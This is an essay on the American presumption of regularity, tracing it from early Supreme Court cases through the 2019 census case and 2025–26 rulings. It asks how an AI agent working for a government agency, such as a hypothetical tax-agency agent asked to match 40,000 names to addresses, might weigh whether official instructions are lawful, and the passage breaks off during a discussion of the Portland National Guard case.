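# The presumption of regularity and whether government AI should presume official instructions lawful

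## The presumption of regularity and the question for government AI

The presumption of regularity is a working assumption of American courts that public officials have properly discharged their duties, unless there is clear evidence that they have not. Judges have relied on it for two centuries to decide lawsuits about what officials did. A newer question is whether an AI system that works for a public agency should start from a similar assumption about its instructions. Suppose an official at a tax agency gives the agency's AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) a list of 40,000 names and tells it to match them against tax records and return each person's current address. Federal law makes tax returns confidential, with listed exceptions, so whether the instruction is lawful depends on facts that the request may not contain, such as which office wants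 the addresses, what it wants them for and whether the right officer signed.

The agent could ask for proof of legal authority every time, which would make it slow and tiresome to use. It could also treat every official instruction as lawful, regardless of what else it found. A rebuttable presumption, a rule to treat something as true until enough evidence is produced against it, falls between these options. An agent with such a rule would match the names unless something in the request or the files suggested that the instruction was unlawful. Its behavior would then depend heavily on how strong that evidence had to be.

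Government AI is an AI system that carries out tasks for a public agency on the instructions of its officials, such as the tax agency's agent or a system that sorts benefit claims for a welfare office. A chatbot that helps a citizen fill in a tax return is not government AI, because it takes its instructions from the citizen. The question became practical by 2026 because agents can now finish long jobs without an employee looking at each step, and because some contracts contain "any lawful use" clauses. These clauses let the government use a system for every purpose the law permits, but do not specify who decides what the law permits. Judges have also grown warier of the government's word. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) lists over 60 cases, up to November 20, 2025, in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations.

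Human officials have already disagreed about a similar request for tax records, as the law scholars Gavoor and Platt describe in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (2022). In a 2021 legal opinion on a House committee's request for former President Trump's tax returns, the Biden administration concluded that officials must presume congressional subpoenas valid and within Congress's authority. The Trump administration had taken the opposite view in 2019.

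A presumption that an instruction is *lawful* would also go further than the one many judges apply. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, explains that courts accept an agency's account of its process, facts and reasons, but do not assume that the resulting decision is reasonable or legal. Gavoor and Platt define the presumption more broadly, as an assumption that federal officers discharge their duties "lawfully and consistently", and count at least fourteen ways courts have applied it. Much of this variation began with the early cases, which dealt with quite different problems.

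### From a Latin maxim to *Chemical Foundation*

The idea is older than the United States. English lawyers expressed it in a Latin maxim, *omnia praesumuntur rite et solemniter esse acta donec probetur in contrarium*, meaning that a court should presume everything was done properly and formally until someone proves otherwise. Gavoor and Platt give *Rex v. Gordon*, a criminal case of 1789, as a typical use. The prosecutor had to show that the victim, a parish constable, had died while carrying out his duties. The court accepted evidence from witnesses who knew him as the constable, and did not require proof that the parish had properly elected him.

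American courts adopted the idea, and the U.S. Supreme Court stated it early on in *Ross v. Reed* (1816), a dispute over land in Tennessee. Reed's title went back to an entry (a registered claim to vacant land) that John McDowell had made in 1779. The survey and the later grant described Reed as McDowell's assignee, but Reed offered no separate proof that he had bought the claim. Ross, who held under an older grant, objected that the description proved nothing. The Court answered that judges generally "presume that public officers act correctly" unless someone shows otherwise. It therefore presumed that the surveyor had seen sufficient evidence of Reed's ownership, and it thought the presumption stronger because a second officer had then issued the grant. This was only *prima facie* evidence, meaning evidence that suffices unless someone rebuts it.

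Most early uses of the presumption were modest. A document or signature was missing, nobody had any particular reason to suspect foul play, and courts used the presumption to fill the gap. Gavoor and Platt (2021), in *A History, Taxonomy and Qualified Defense of the Presumption of Regularity*, also find bolder uses. An 1814 case concerned a law requiring customs collectors to detain any vessel they believed was intended to evade a trade embargo. The Supreme Court presumed that the collector had held that belief. This presumption about an official's state of mind comes close to what courts now call the presumption of good faith, which assumes that officials' motives are honest and their stated reasons are the real ones. Gavoor and Platt complain that courts confuse the two. They would apply the presumption of regularity only to whether an official completed a routine act, and they think motives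 deserve closer scrutiny.

*Martin v. Mott* (1827) is closer to the tax agency agent's situation, because the person who doubted the official act had received an order. Jacob Mott, a private in the New York militia, failed to report for service in 1814, when the state's governor called out the militia at the President's request during the war with Britain. A court martial fined Mott $96, and a deputy marshal named Martin seized some of Mott's goods to cover the fine. Mott sued to get them back. Among many other objections, he argued that the President could call out the militia only in an emergency such as an invasion or the danger of one, and that Martin's pleadings never stated that there had been one.

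Justice Joseph Story, writing for the Supreme Court, gave two separate answers. The first was that Congress had made the President the judge of whether the emergency existed, so no officer, soldier or jury could reopen the President's decision. Story reasoned that if soldiers paused to weigh the evidence behind a call to arms, the enemy might succeed before anyone resisted, and that some of the evidence might have to stay secret. He pointed to elections and the watchfulness of Congress as safeguards against abuse of the power. His second answer was the presumption of regularity. Martin did not have to plead that the emergency existed, because every public officer is "presumed to act in obedience to his duty" until the contrary appears, and this holds all the more for the President.

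Lawyers still quote that remark about duty. But a presumption alone would have left Mott free to prove that there was no danger of invasion, and Story read the statute as barring him from doing so. The case concerned one fact, which Congress had entrusted to one person's judgment, so it is weaker support than it seems for a general rule that subordinates should presume orders lawful.

The modern form of the presumption comes from *United States v. Chemical Foundation*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1926. During the First World War, Congress allowed an official called the Alien Property Custodian to seize enemy property, which came to include German patents on dyes, medicines and other chemicals. A. Mitchell Palmer, who held the post until March 1919, wanted American industry to have the patents. He planned for a new company, the Chemical Foundation, to buy them and license them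 on equal terms to American manufacturers. The statute required a public sale to the highest bidder unless the President ordered otherwise and stated reasons in the public interest. President Wilson had delegated this power to Frank Polk, the counselor of the State Department, who signed two orders in 1919 that allowed a private sale. The Foundation paid $271,850 in all for the patents, which *Time* numbered at 4,800. Francis Garvan, the Custodian who signed the transfers, was also the Foundation's president.

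After a new administration took office, President Harding demanded the patents back in July 1922. The newspaper report *Harding Asks for Chemical Patent Probe* described the demand as wholly unexpected. It failed, and in September the United States sued, "by direction of President Harding", according to the Third Circuit's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925). The government alleged that domestic manufacturers had conspired to get the patents at nominal prices and had deceived Wilson, the Custodian and other officials. It also argued that Polk had signed the orders without knowing the material facts.

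The government lost at trial, on appeal and in the Supreme Court. Both lower courts had found no conspiracy or deception, and the justices accepted those findings. They relied on the presumption to decide what Polk knew. "In the absence of clear evidence to the contrary", the Court wrote, courts presume that public officers have properly discharged their duties, so it presumed that Polk knew the material facts when he acted. It presumed the same of Wilson, who had ratified the sales in 1920. The Court also said that courts would not review whether the reasons stated in Polk's orders were valid, or whether the facts behind them were true.

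The government lost the case that is now the leading authority for trusting it. One administration tried to undo another's acts, and the presumption protected those acts. Gavoor and Platt call this using the presumption as a sword against the government rather than a shield. The presumption therefore applies to what an officer did in office, not to what the officials now in charge want a court to believe. If the tax agency's agent had been at work in 1922, it would have had Polk's orders in its files and an instruction from Harding's officials to treat the sales as void. A presumption in favor of official acts would not have meant that the agent should simply obey the latest message.

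The word "clear" has mattered more than the facts of the case. Earlier rulings had mostly required a challenger to make only some affirmative showing to the contrary. Gavoor and Platt argue that the Court raised the standard without noticing, relying on precedents that do not justify it. They may overstate this a little. In their footnotes, they quote an 1890 ruling that required "clear and unequivocal proof of mistake" to upset a court's approval of an official's fee account, and they describe as similar a 1903 ruling that *Chemical Foundation* cites. A demanding standard therefore already existed for accounts that a judge had approved, and in 1926 the Court stated it for the official acts of public officers in general.

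### How a rebuttable presumption works

In the law of evidence, a presumption lets a court accept one fact as true because someone has proved another. In the stock example, the sender proves that a letter was mailed, and the court accepts that it arrived unless the other side offers evidence that it did not.

Lawyers distinguish two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in one's favor. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption in a federal civil case shifts only the burden of production. The party it runs against must produce evidence to rebut it, while the burden of persuasion "remains on the party who had it originally". Minnesota has much the same rule, and the official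 comment to the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* calls a presumption a "procedural device" for satisfying the burden of production.

On a view named after the scholar James Bradley Thayer, the presumption disappears once contrary evidence comes in. If the addressee testifies that no letter came, the sender must persuade the jury without the presumption's help, though jurors may still reflect that mail usually arrives. On the rival view, named after Edmund Morgan, the burden of persuasion moves to the addressee and stays there. The addressee must convince the jury that the letter never came, and loses if the jurors cannot decide.

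The drafters of the federal rule preferred Morgan's view. In a note reproduced in Crushendo's study guide *Federal Rules of Evidence*, they objected that a bursting presumption has too "slight and evanescent" an effect, because it vanishes as soon as somebody offers evidence that could support a contrary finding, even if nobody believes that evidence. Congress amended the draft. The evidence-law chapter *Federal Rule 301* explains that courts and commentators now hold that Congress adopted essentially Thayer's view, so a presumption falls once there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find against it.

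The presumption of regularity does not fit either scheme well. People who sue the government usually bear the burden of persuasion already, because they are the plaintiffs, so a rule that only shifted that burden would add little. The "clear evidence" wording instead raises the amount of proof that the challenger needs. In *Chemical Foundation* the United States was the plaintiff, and would have had to prove its allegations with or without a presumption. Gavoor and Platt observe that judges rarely explain whether they are applying the presumption or just the ordinary rule that a plaintiff must show a claim to be more likely true than not. The Supreme Court did little to clarify the matter in 2004, when it described the presumption as "less a rule of evidence than a general working principle".

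These differences would decide what the agent at the tax agency does next. Suppose the official would normally have to show legal authority for the request, but the agent presumes the authority exists. Partway through the list, it opens a memo in which an agency lawyer concludes that no exception to tax secrecy covers the job. If the agent follows Thayer, the memo ends the presumption, and the official must now show the authority. If it follows Morgan, it keeps matching names unless the memo, weighed against the rest of the file, makes the instruction more likely unlawful than lawful. Under the wording of *Chemical Foundation*, it may keep going even then, unless the evidence of illegality is clear.

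## What courts presume about the government and what rebuts it

The tax agency's agent could presume that the right officer signed the request for the addresses of the 40,000 people on its list, that the investigation described in the request exists, that this investigation is the real reason for the request, or that tax law allows the disclosure. Lawyers have used "presumption of regularity" for all four. But courts are much more willing to presume that someone signed a form than that the law permits what the form authorizes.

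### Steps, facts, reasons and legality

Courts apply the presumption most generously to procedure. In the *Confiscation Cases* (1873), which Gavoor and Platt list among the early uses, a statute required the President to authorize a seizure of property. A marshal had seized the property on the orders of a district attorney, whose instructions stated that the Attorney General had ordered it "by virtue of the act of Congress". The Supreme Court presumed that the President had authorized the seizure. The marshal was three levels below the President, much as an AI agent would be in a large department.

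This form of the presumption may have less effect than it seems to. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* points out that courts have always been willing to hear claims that an agency skipped a required step.

Courts also presume that some official statements of fact are accurate, though judges disagree about how far this should go. *Latif v. Obama* (2011) concerned a detainee at Guantánamo Bay and an intelligence report of uncertain reliability. The majority of a federal appeals court in Washington presumed that the official who wrote the report had accurately summarized what the source said, but not that the source had told the truth. Judge David Tatel, dissenting, thought even this went too far, and called it "quite different from assuming the mail is delivered". The majority replied that courts regularly apply the presumption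 to documents produced by opaque and unfamiliar processes.

In 2018 a federal judge refused the plaintiffs' request to presume that the President's tweets rested on documents in the government's possession. An official's remark is not reliable merely because an official made it.

Courts have mostly declined to examine a person's reasons, which are harder to check than a signature. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) ended a long dispute over what livestock traders could charge for their services. The trial court had let the traders question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached his decision. The Supreme Court held that it should not have, because judges assume that such officials are "men of conscience and intellectual discipline". It did so even though the Secretary had publicly criticized one of the Court's earlier rulings in the dispute. Kranz traces the idea to a 1907 case in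 which the Court compared a state tax board to a jury, whose members nobody may cross-examine about their motives.

Courts do not extend the same trust to the government's view of the law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, which since 1984 had required judges to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute even when they would have read it differently. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most challenges to federal agencies, which instructs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". The Act sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's factual findings and policy choices, but none for its legal conclusions. An agency's reading does not bind judges, but it can still persuade them, particularly if the agency has reasoned carefully and held the same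 view over time.

The presumption of regularity never included a general presumption of legality, so *Loper Bright* did not take one away. In a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court refused to equate the presumption of regularity given to agencies with the presumption that statutes are constitutional. Kranz also cites *Khalil v. Joyce*, a March 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in New York refused to let the government rely on the presumption to settle a constitutional question.

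The doctrine therefore gives only a little direct support for presuming that an official instruction is legal. Courts presume that a person acting in a public office holds the office properly and has authority to act, which is partly a legal conclusion. They sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, although the Supreme Court tightened the conditions for this in 2019. When Congress gives discretion to an official, courts check the limits of that discretion and then largely leave the official's choice alone.

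An agent that copied the courts would presume that the proper officer had approved the address request and that the facts in it were true. It would still have to determine whether tax law permits the disclosure on those facts. But judges decide legal questions for themselves because that is their job, and it is not obviously the agent's job. The case for letting an agent presume legality would need a basis other than court practice, such as the rules for subordinates who receive orders.

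### The European presumption of validity

European law comes closer to presuming legality. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), the European Court of Justice considered a European Commission decision to fine producers of PVC, a plastic, for running a cartel. A lower court had found serious irregularities in how the Commission adopted the decision, including changes to the text after the commissioners approved it, and had concluded that the decision was legally non-existent.

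The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that courts must in principle presume the acts of European institutions lawful, so even a defective act has legal effect until a court annuls it or the institution withdraws it. But an act has no legal effect, even temporarily, if its defect is so grave and so obvious that the legal order cannot tolerate it. The Court reserved this exception for extreme situations because it had to balance respect for the law against people's need to rely on official decisions. It still annulled the PVC decision, because the Commission had not properly authenticated the text.

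Germany has a similar rule. Under section 44 of its Administrative Procedure Act, an administrative act is void if it has a particularly serious defect that would be obvious from a sensible look at all the circumstances. The section also makes some acts void whether or not they meet that test, including written decisions that do not reveal which authority issued them and acts that require someone to commit a criminal offense. Other unlawful acts generally remain in effect until an authority withdraws them or a court annuls them.

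This rule suits an AI agent less well than it seems to, although it would conveniently let the agent carry out any instruction unless something is badly and plainly wrong with it. A German lawyer can call an act unlawful and still treat it as binding, so the rule determines who must put up with a bad decision until someone corrects it. It also covers only decisions with direct legal effect on people outside the administration, such as a tax bill or a building permit. An official's internal instruction to match some names is normally not an administrative act in this sense, so neither the presumption nor its exception would apply to it.

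American agency decisions also usually stay in force until a court sets them aside, so the difference in practice is smaller than the difference in vocabulary. American judges do not normally call this a presumption that the decision is legal.

### Fourteen uses and a proposal to narrow them

Courts have used the term loosely. Gavoor and Platt count at least fourteen uses, though their table has fifteen rows, two of which they mark as doubtful. The use they rank as most cited is the presumption that an official has authority to act. Other uses have much less to do with authority. Courts presume that an agency has handed over all the documents behind its decision, that a prosecutor has not chosen defendants for unconstitutional reasons, and that an agency which has stopped doing something will not start again once the lawsuit ends. One row is *Chevron* deference, which the Court has since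 abolished.

Courts have applied the presumption to cabinet secretaries, junior employees, judges and foreign governments. A person suing the government can use it too, for instance to show that a letter sent through the Postal Service arrived. In 2021, one appeals court declined to extend the presumption from senior executive officers to police investigations on the street, because judges routinely examine police officers' motives.

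Gavoor and Platt's main example of the difference between regularity and good faith is *Kerry v. Din* (2015), in which an American citizen challenged the refusal of her husband's visa. The government had cited a statute on terrorism and explained nothing further. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose opinion controlled the result, thought the citation was enough unless she could show bad faith. Gavoor and Platt say that Kennedy presumed innocent motives but did not presume that the government had performed any particular act. Earlier in the article, however, they say he presumed that the consular officer had found the facts the statute required, and they call this the traditional presumption of regularity. Both descriptions are defensible, because accepting the bare citation meant trusting both the officer's work and the officer's motives. Accepting an instruction will often require the same trust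 from an AI agent.

Gavoor and Platt propose a much narrower presumption. It would cover only ministerial matters, meaning routine duties that leave an official little choice, such as serving a subpoena or compiling a record. The government could not use it to defend the factual or legal substance of a decision. A challenger could rebut it by showing that the official more likely than not failed to do the task, which is the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. Gavoor and Platt add that the "clear evidence" wording of *Chemical Foundation* has no basis in the Administrative Procedure Act.

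They would still keep a presumption because officials swear an oath to support the Constitution, courts owe some respect to another branch of government, and senior officials would have no time for anything else if they constantly had to prove they had followed the rules.

One difficulty with the proposal is that challengers usually bear the burden of persuasion already, so a presumption that can be rebutted on the balance of probabilities would add little. Gavoor and Platt more or less accept this, writing that the default rule does exactly what the presumption should be doing.

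The other difficulty is that they would give the President and department heads the most benefit from the presumption and ordinary employees little or none, partly because senior officers are closer to the voters. Kranz describes a rival view, that career employees are the ones who keep an agency's procedures regular from one administration to the next, and she thinks the cases support it. When courts have found the presumption rebutted, the evidence has often shown senior officials deciding in advance, or overriding their own scientists for political reasons. If she is right, the agent should not automatically trust an instruction from the top of a department more than one from a career lawyer.

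Gavoor and Platt also briefly consider AI, and conclude that courts should not presume that an AI's acts are regular. An AI system takes no oath and receives no appointment, and they think its use in government seriously lacks accountability. What the system should presume about the people instructing it is a separate question. An agency could expect its agent to trust a signed request and still have to prove in court that the agent handled the records properly.

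### How challengers rebutted the presumption before 2025

The leading case on rebuttal is *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), in which Justice Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court. It concerned a plan to run a six-lane highway through a 342-acre park in Memphis. The road would have destroyed 26 acres and cut off the zoo from the rest of the park. Congress had barred federal money for highways through public parks unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. The Secretary of Transportation approved the road without explaining why either condition held. Local residents and conservation groups claimed he had simply gone along with the city council.

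The government defended the Secretary's decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The lower courts accepted these and refused to let the challengers question a former highway official, believing that judges could not probe an administrator's thinking. Justice Marshall agreed that the decision deserved a presumption of regularity, but the presumption did not protect it from a "thorough, probing, in-depth review". A court still had to ask whether the Secretary had stayed within his legal authority, considered the relevant factors without a clear error of judgment, and followed the required procedure. Explanations written after the decision were not an adequate basis for that review.

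Marshall sent the case back for review on the documents the Secretary had when he decided. He said a judge may also question the officials involved, but if they made findings at the time of the decision, the challenger must first make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". If they made no findings, the judge may ask them to explain the decision without such a showing. Justice Hugo Black would have returned the whole matter to the Secretary because he saw nothing in the record to suggest that the Secretary had tried to obey Congress.

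Under what became known as the record rule, courts judge an agency on its stated reasons and its own file. If a challenger makes the "strong showing" needed for an exception, the judge may order the agency to add missing documents, answer written questions or produce officials to testify. Rebutting the presumption in this way does not win the case, because the judge still has to decide whether the action was lawful.

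Before 2025, judges seldom found evidence strong enough to rebut the presumption, but they did so under presidents of both parties. Kranz collects examples. In a 2006 case, political appointees at the Food and Drug Administration had overridden a scientific committee, and staff had objected strenuously that the decision rested on improper grounds. In a 1997 case, the evidence suggested that political pressure had influenced a decision about land for Native American tribes. In 2010, a conservation group used a freedom of information request to obtain documents that the Forest Service had left out of its official record. The challengers in these cases needed more than speculation, and they had objections from insiders, missing papers or a marked departure from the agency's normal practice. An AI agent with access to an agency's files might come across the same kinds of evidence.

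Criminal defendants have had a harder time rebutting the presumption. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants whom the federal government had charged with dealing in crack cocaine said that prosecutors had selected them because they were Black, and asked for the government's files on how it chose its cases. Their main evidence was a list of 24 similar cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with Black defendants. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's decision, the trial judge ordered the government to hand over material, and dismissed the case when the government indicated that it would not.

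In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Rehnquist wrote for the Court that the defendants' evidence was not enough even to obtain the government's files. They first had to show that the government had declined to prosecute people of other races in a similar position. As Gavoor and Platt recount, he relied on the presumption of regularity and its "clear evidence" standard, and worried that outside inquiry into their motives would make prosecutors less effective.

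An obvious objection is that the best evidence about people whom prosecutors did not charge is in the prosecutors' files, which the defendants could not see unless they already had such evidence. The Court thought they could have looked for people of other races whom California had prosecuted in state court and whom federal officers had known about. That was possible, but it was a lot to ask of a defendant before trial. Few later defendants have met this standard. An AI agent in the prosecutor's office might not face this obstacle, because it might already have access to the files.

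The Court used a milder test in *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004), a dispute about photographs of a dead White House lawyer. The requester suspected that the government had mishandled its investigation of the death. The Court required evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the alleged impropriety "might have occurred", which is a lower standard than clear evidence that it did occur. The Court still required evidence because accusations against the government are easy to make and hard to disprove. An AI agent that had found one troubling memo would behave very differently under the two tests.

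Gavoor and Platt estimated how often challengers succeed by searching a legal database for federal decisions up to August 2021 that mentioned the presumption close to the word "rebutted". They found 93 decisions that ruled on whether the presumption had been rebutted, and the challenger had succeeded in 23, about a quarter. They caution that the search missed many cases. The success rate is probably also too high, since people with no evidence tend not to raise the issue.

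### The census case

The most important rebuttal before 2025 came in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided that the 2020 census should ask people whether they were citizens. Justice Gorsuch noted in an earlier opinion in the dispute, *In re Department of Commerce*, that most censuses in American history had asked about citizenship. Ross cited the Justice Department's statement that the data would help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in voting. Several states and interest groups sued.

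In 2018 the trial judge found a strong showing of bad faith and allowed the challengers to look beyond the official record. He ordered Ross and a senior Justice Department official to testify. The Supreme Court blocked Ross's testimony but let the rest of the inquiry go ahead.

Above the Law reprinted a chronology from Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion, based on the inquiry and a fuller set of government documents. Ross had wanted the question from the time he took office and told his staff to make it happen. He waited while they explored whether another agency would ask for the data, then approached the Attorney General himself. Ross gave the Justice Department's request as his reason, but his own department had solicited it.

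Roberts concluded that the Constitution allowed a citizenship question, that Ross had not violated the Census Act by adding one, and that his choice was reasonable on the evidence before him. The trial judge had ordered the wider inquiry too early, but the additional documents showed that it was justified, so the Court considered all the evidence that had come out. The Court found that this evidence did not match Ross's explanation for adding the question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Court voted five to four to uphold the trial judge's decision to send the matter back to the department.

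The case is an unusually clear example of the difference between an official's reason and the legality of the act. Ross could lawfully have added the question, but he lost because the Court did not believe his reason for adding it. Roberts wrote that the Court's review was deferential, but that judges did not have to show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The phrase comes from a 1977 appeals court opinion, and the Court used it again in *Trump v. Cook* in June 2026. Courthouse News also quoted Roberts's explanation that the law requires agencies to give genuine reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and that review would be an empty ritual if courts accepted contrived ones.

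According to the Federalist Society's account of the case, the Court returned the decision to the agency because Ross had not adequately explained it. The department could in principle have tried again with a better explanation, but the administration dropped the citizenship question a few weeks later.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He accused the majority of paying "only lipservice" to the presumption of regularity. He argued that executive officers, like judges, take an oath to support the Constitution, and that courts owe them the benefit of the doubt. He thought a judge who already distrusted an administration could assemble ordinary facts into something that looked like a conspiracy. He hoped later courts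 would treat the ruling as an aberration.

Thomas had a point about mixed motives. Officials often want a policy before they have worked out the best argument for it, and they routinely ask other agencies for support. The majority accepted that a court may not reject a decision merely because politics influenced it, but objected that the Voting Rights Act seemed to have played no real part in this one. The majority did not explain how to tell a reason officials adopted late from one that was never real, and in most disputes challengers will have fewer internal documents to rely on than they had here.

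Three years later, in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Court still required strong evidence to rebut the presumption. The Biden administration had ended a program that sent certain migrants back to Mexico to wait for their immigration hearings. After a court rejected its first memorandum, it issued a second with fuller reasons. The challengers argued that the new reasons were an after-the-fact defense of the old decision and that the government had produced its record late. The Court applied the presumption of regularity and accepted the second memorandum as a new decision. It ruled that the challengers' complaints fell short of the strong showing of bad faith in the census case.

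## The rulings since 2025 that declined to apply the presumption

In the census case, the challengers had internal documents showing how Secretary Ross had arranged his own justification. Since January 2025, judges have often distrusted the government on less evidence. Some did so after officials disobeyed an order, and others after officials publicly announced a motive that their lawyers then denied in court. Only some of these rulings mention the presumption of regularity, and judges do not always say whether a challenger had rebutted it or whether it never applied. The judges' reasons for distrust are more useful here than whether they invoked the presumption, because the designers of a government AI system would have to decide which of these signs it should detect.

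### Disobeyed orders

The best-documented case began on March 15, 2025. President Trump had signed a proclamation applying the Alien Enemies Act to members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The 1798 law lets the government detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a war or invasion. Five Venezuelans who denied belonging to the gang sued in Washington at 1:12 a.m., before the White House had published the proclamation. Chief Judge James Boasberg reconstructed the rest of the day in *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025).

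At a hearing that began at 5 p.m., Boasberg asked whether the government planned any removals under the proclamation in the next day or two. Its lawyer did not know, and the judge adjourned at 5:22 so that the lawyer could find out. Two planes carrying Venezuelans left Texas at about 5:25 and 5:45. When the hearing resumed, the lawyer still had no flight details. At about 6:45 Boasberg told him that anyone covered by the proclamation who was in the air had to come back to the United States, and at 7:25 he issued a written order that barred the government from "removing" them. The planes stopped in Honduras for several hours and landed after midnight in El Salvador, where most of the passengers went to a prison. Salvadoran officials refused to take the women, so the U.S. government flew them back, which suggests that it could have flown the others back too.

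Two days later another government lawyer told Boasberg that he could not disclose anything about the flights, even privately, because of diplomatic and security concerns. The President and the Secretary of State had already reposted a three-minute video showing the planes, the runway and the faces of many detainees and guards. The government's main defense was that the planes had left American airspace before the judge gave his order, so the passengers had already been "removed". Boasberg replied that this would make his instruction to bring people back meaningless. He also found a brief that some of the same lawyers had signed five days before the flights, in which they argued that a removal is complete only when the person lawfully enters another country. In April he found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt, the offense of deliberately disobeying a court.

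Government lawyers had disagreed about the order that evening. According to Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry* (2026), which is highly critical of the government, a Justice Department lawyer emailed the agencies at 6:48 that the judge had ordered the return of anyone in the air. At 7:18 he asked them to confirm that nobody covered by the order would leave the planes, "to avoid contempt". Two much more senior department officials, Todd Blanche and Emil Bove, advised Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, that the written order did not forbid the transfer. Noem told her officials to go ahead. The lawyers handling the case learned of this advice only after the Venezuelans were in Salvadoran custody.

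An AI agent managing the transfer might have had an instruction from a cabinet secretary, backed by senior legal advice, and emails from the lawyers who knew the case best warning that the transfer was illegal. The agent could not have worked out whom to believe by presuming that officials do their duty.

Nine days before Boasberg's contempt finding, the Supreme Court ruled that the Venezuelans should have sued in the district where the government was holding them. It also held unanimously that the government must give people notice and a chance to go to court before removing them under the Act. Boasberg based his finding on the rule that everyone must obey even a mistaken order until a court reverses it. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the finding in August 2025. The full court voted eight to three against reviving it, as Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe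 Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025) reported, but several judges wrote that he could resume his investigation.

He tried to, and in April 2026 a second panel ordered him to stop (*In re Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The majority thought his order was not clear enough to support a criminal charge. The full court set that ruling aside in June (Eakin, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*, 2026). It heard three hours of argument on September 29. Many of the judges sounded skeptical of the government's case, but they gave no date for a decision (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*, 2026).

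These appeals are about whether Boasberg may keep investigating whom to punish. A judge could think Boasberg's order was too vague for a criminal charge and still conclude that officials had withheld information from the court about planes they knew were leaving.

In March 2025 the government sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia, who lived in Maryland, to El Salvador, although an immigration court had prohibited his removal to that country. In *Abrego Garcia v. Noem* the government admitted the mistake but did little to correct it. Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to help secure his return, and on April 10 the Supreme Court left in place the requirement that it "facilitate" his release. The next day the government's lawyer could not tell Xinis where Abrego Garcia was and had no personal knowledge of any steps to comply.

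As Just Security recounts, Xinis then ordered officials to testify and hand over documents. She found a "willful and bad faith refusal" to cooperate, and in May she called the testimony a "goose egg". The government appealed without success. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, a Reagan appointee, wrote for a unanimous appeals panel that "the respect that courts must accord the Executive must be reciprocated".

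Abrego Garcia came back in June 2025 to face criminal charges. At a hearing in July, Xinis told the government's lawyers, "You have taken the presumption of regularity and you've destroyed it in my view." Newspapers and other judges have often repeated the remark, but she made it in conversation with counsel, not in a formal ruling.

Her later decision on his detention identified more precisely what the government had failed to show. Immigration officers had detained Abrego Garcia again to deport him to a third country. In December 2025 Xinis ordered his release because "no order of removal exists", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge orders release of Kilmar Abrego Garcia from ICE custody* (2025). She did not presume that the missing order existed when the government was relying on it to detain him, although the Supreme Court had presumed in *Ross v. Reed*, two centuries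 earlier, that a surveyor saw papers that nobody could produce.

The government appealed. In *When Judges Can No Longer Trust The Justice Department*, the former federal prosecutor Joyce Vance (2026) writes that Abrego Garcia left voluntarily for Spain in November 2026, with the Justice Department's agreement. She counts the criminal case against him among the administration's failed prosecutions.

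Some agencies have looked for ways around court orders while appearing to follow them. Judge William Smith of Rhode Island, a George W. Bush nominee, barred the Department of Homeland Security from making billions of dollars in disaster relief conditional on states' help with immigration enforcement. The department kept the conditions in its grant terms, to take effect if a higher court lifted his order. In October 2025, Smith quickly concluded that officials were flouting the order (Fortune, 2026).

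Another judge had barred deportations to countries other than a migrant's own unless the migrant could first raise a fear of torture. Ryan Goodman, a law professor and co-editor-in-chief of Just Security, said in *The Trump Administration, the Supreme Court, and the Rule of Law* (Conversations with Bill Kristol, 2026) that the administration responded by using military planes and arguing that the order bound Homeland Security but not the Defense Department. The Supreme Court then sided with the government without explanation.

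### Facts that judges would not accept

Judge Denise Cote of New York ruled on a disclosure of personal data similar to the one in the tax agency example. The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, had given confidential personnel information to staff of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Unions and employees sued. The government argued that the disclosure was proper, relying partly on the presumption of regularity. According to Just Security, the judge found "a gross departure" from the agency's duties under the Privacy Act and from its usual cybersecurity practices. She concluded that this, together with the agency's haste and disorder in giving access, rebutted any presumption.

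The evidence in that case showed that the agency had not followed its rules for sharing such files, so nobody needed to prove what the officials were thinking. An AI agent that normally processes an agency's data requests would be well placed to notice such a departure, perhaps better placed than a judge who reviews the case months later.

In the Portland, Oregon, case, the disputed facts were ones the President had asserted. In September 2025 he announced that he would send troops to protect an immigration building where people had been protesting, and the Defense Department took control of 200 members of the Oregon National Guard. He relied on a statute that lets a president call up the Guard when he cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". *Martin v. Mott* (1827) also favored the government, because Justice Story's opinion treated the President as the judge of whether an emergency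 existed. But in June 2025 an appeals court had read *Mott* to require heavy deference to the President while still letting judges check whether his assessment fell within a range of honest judgment.

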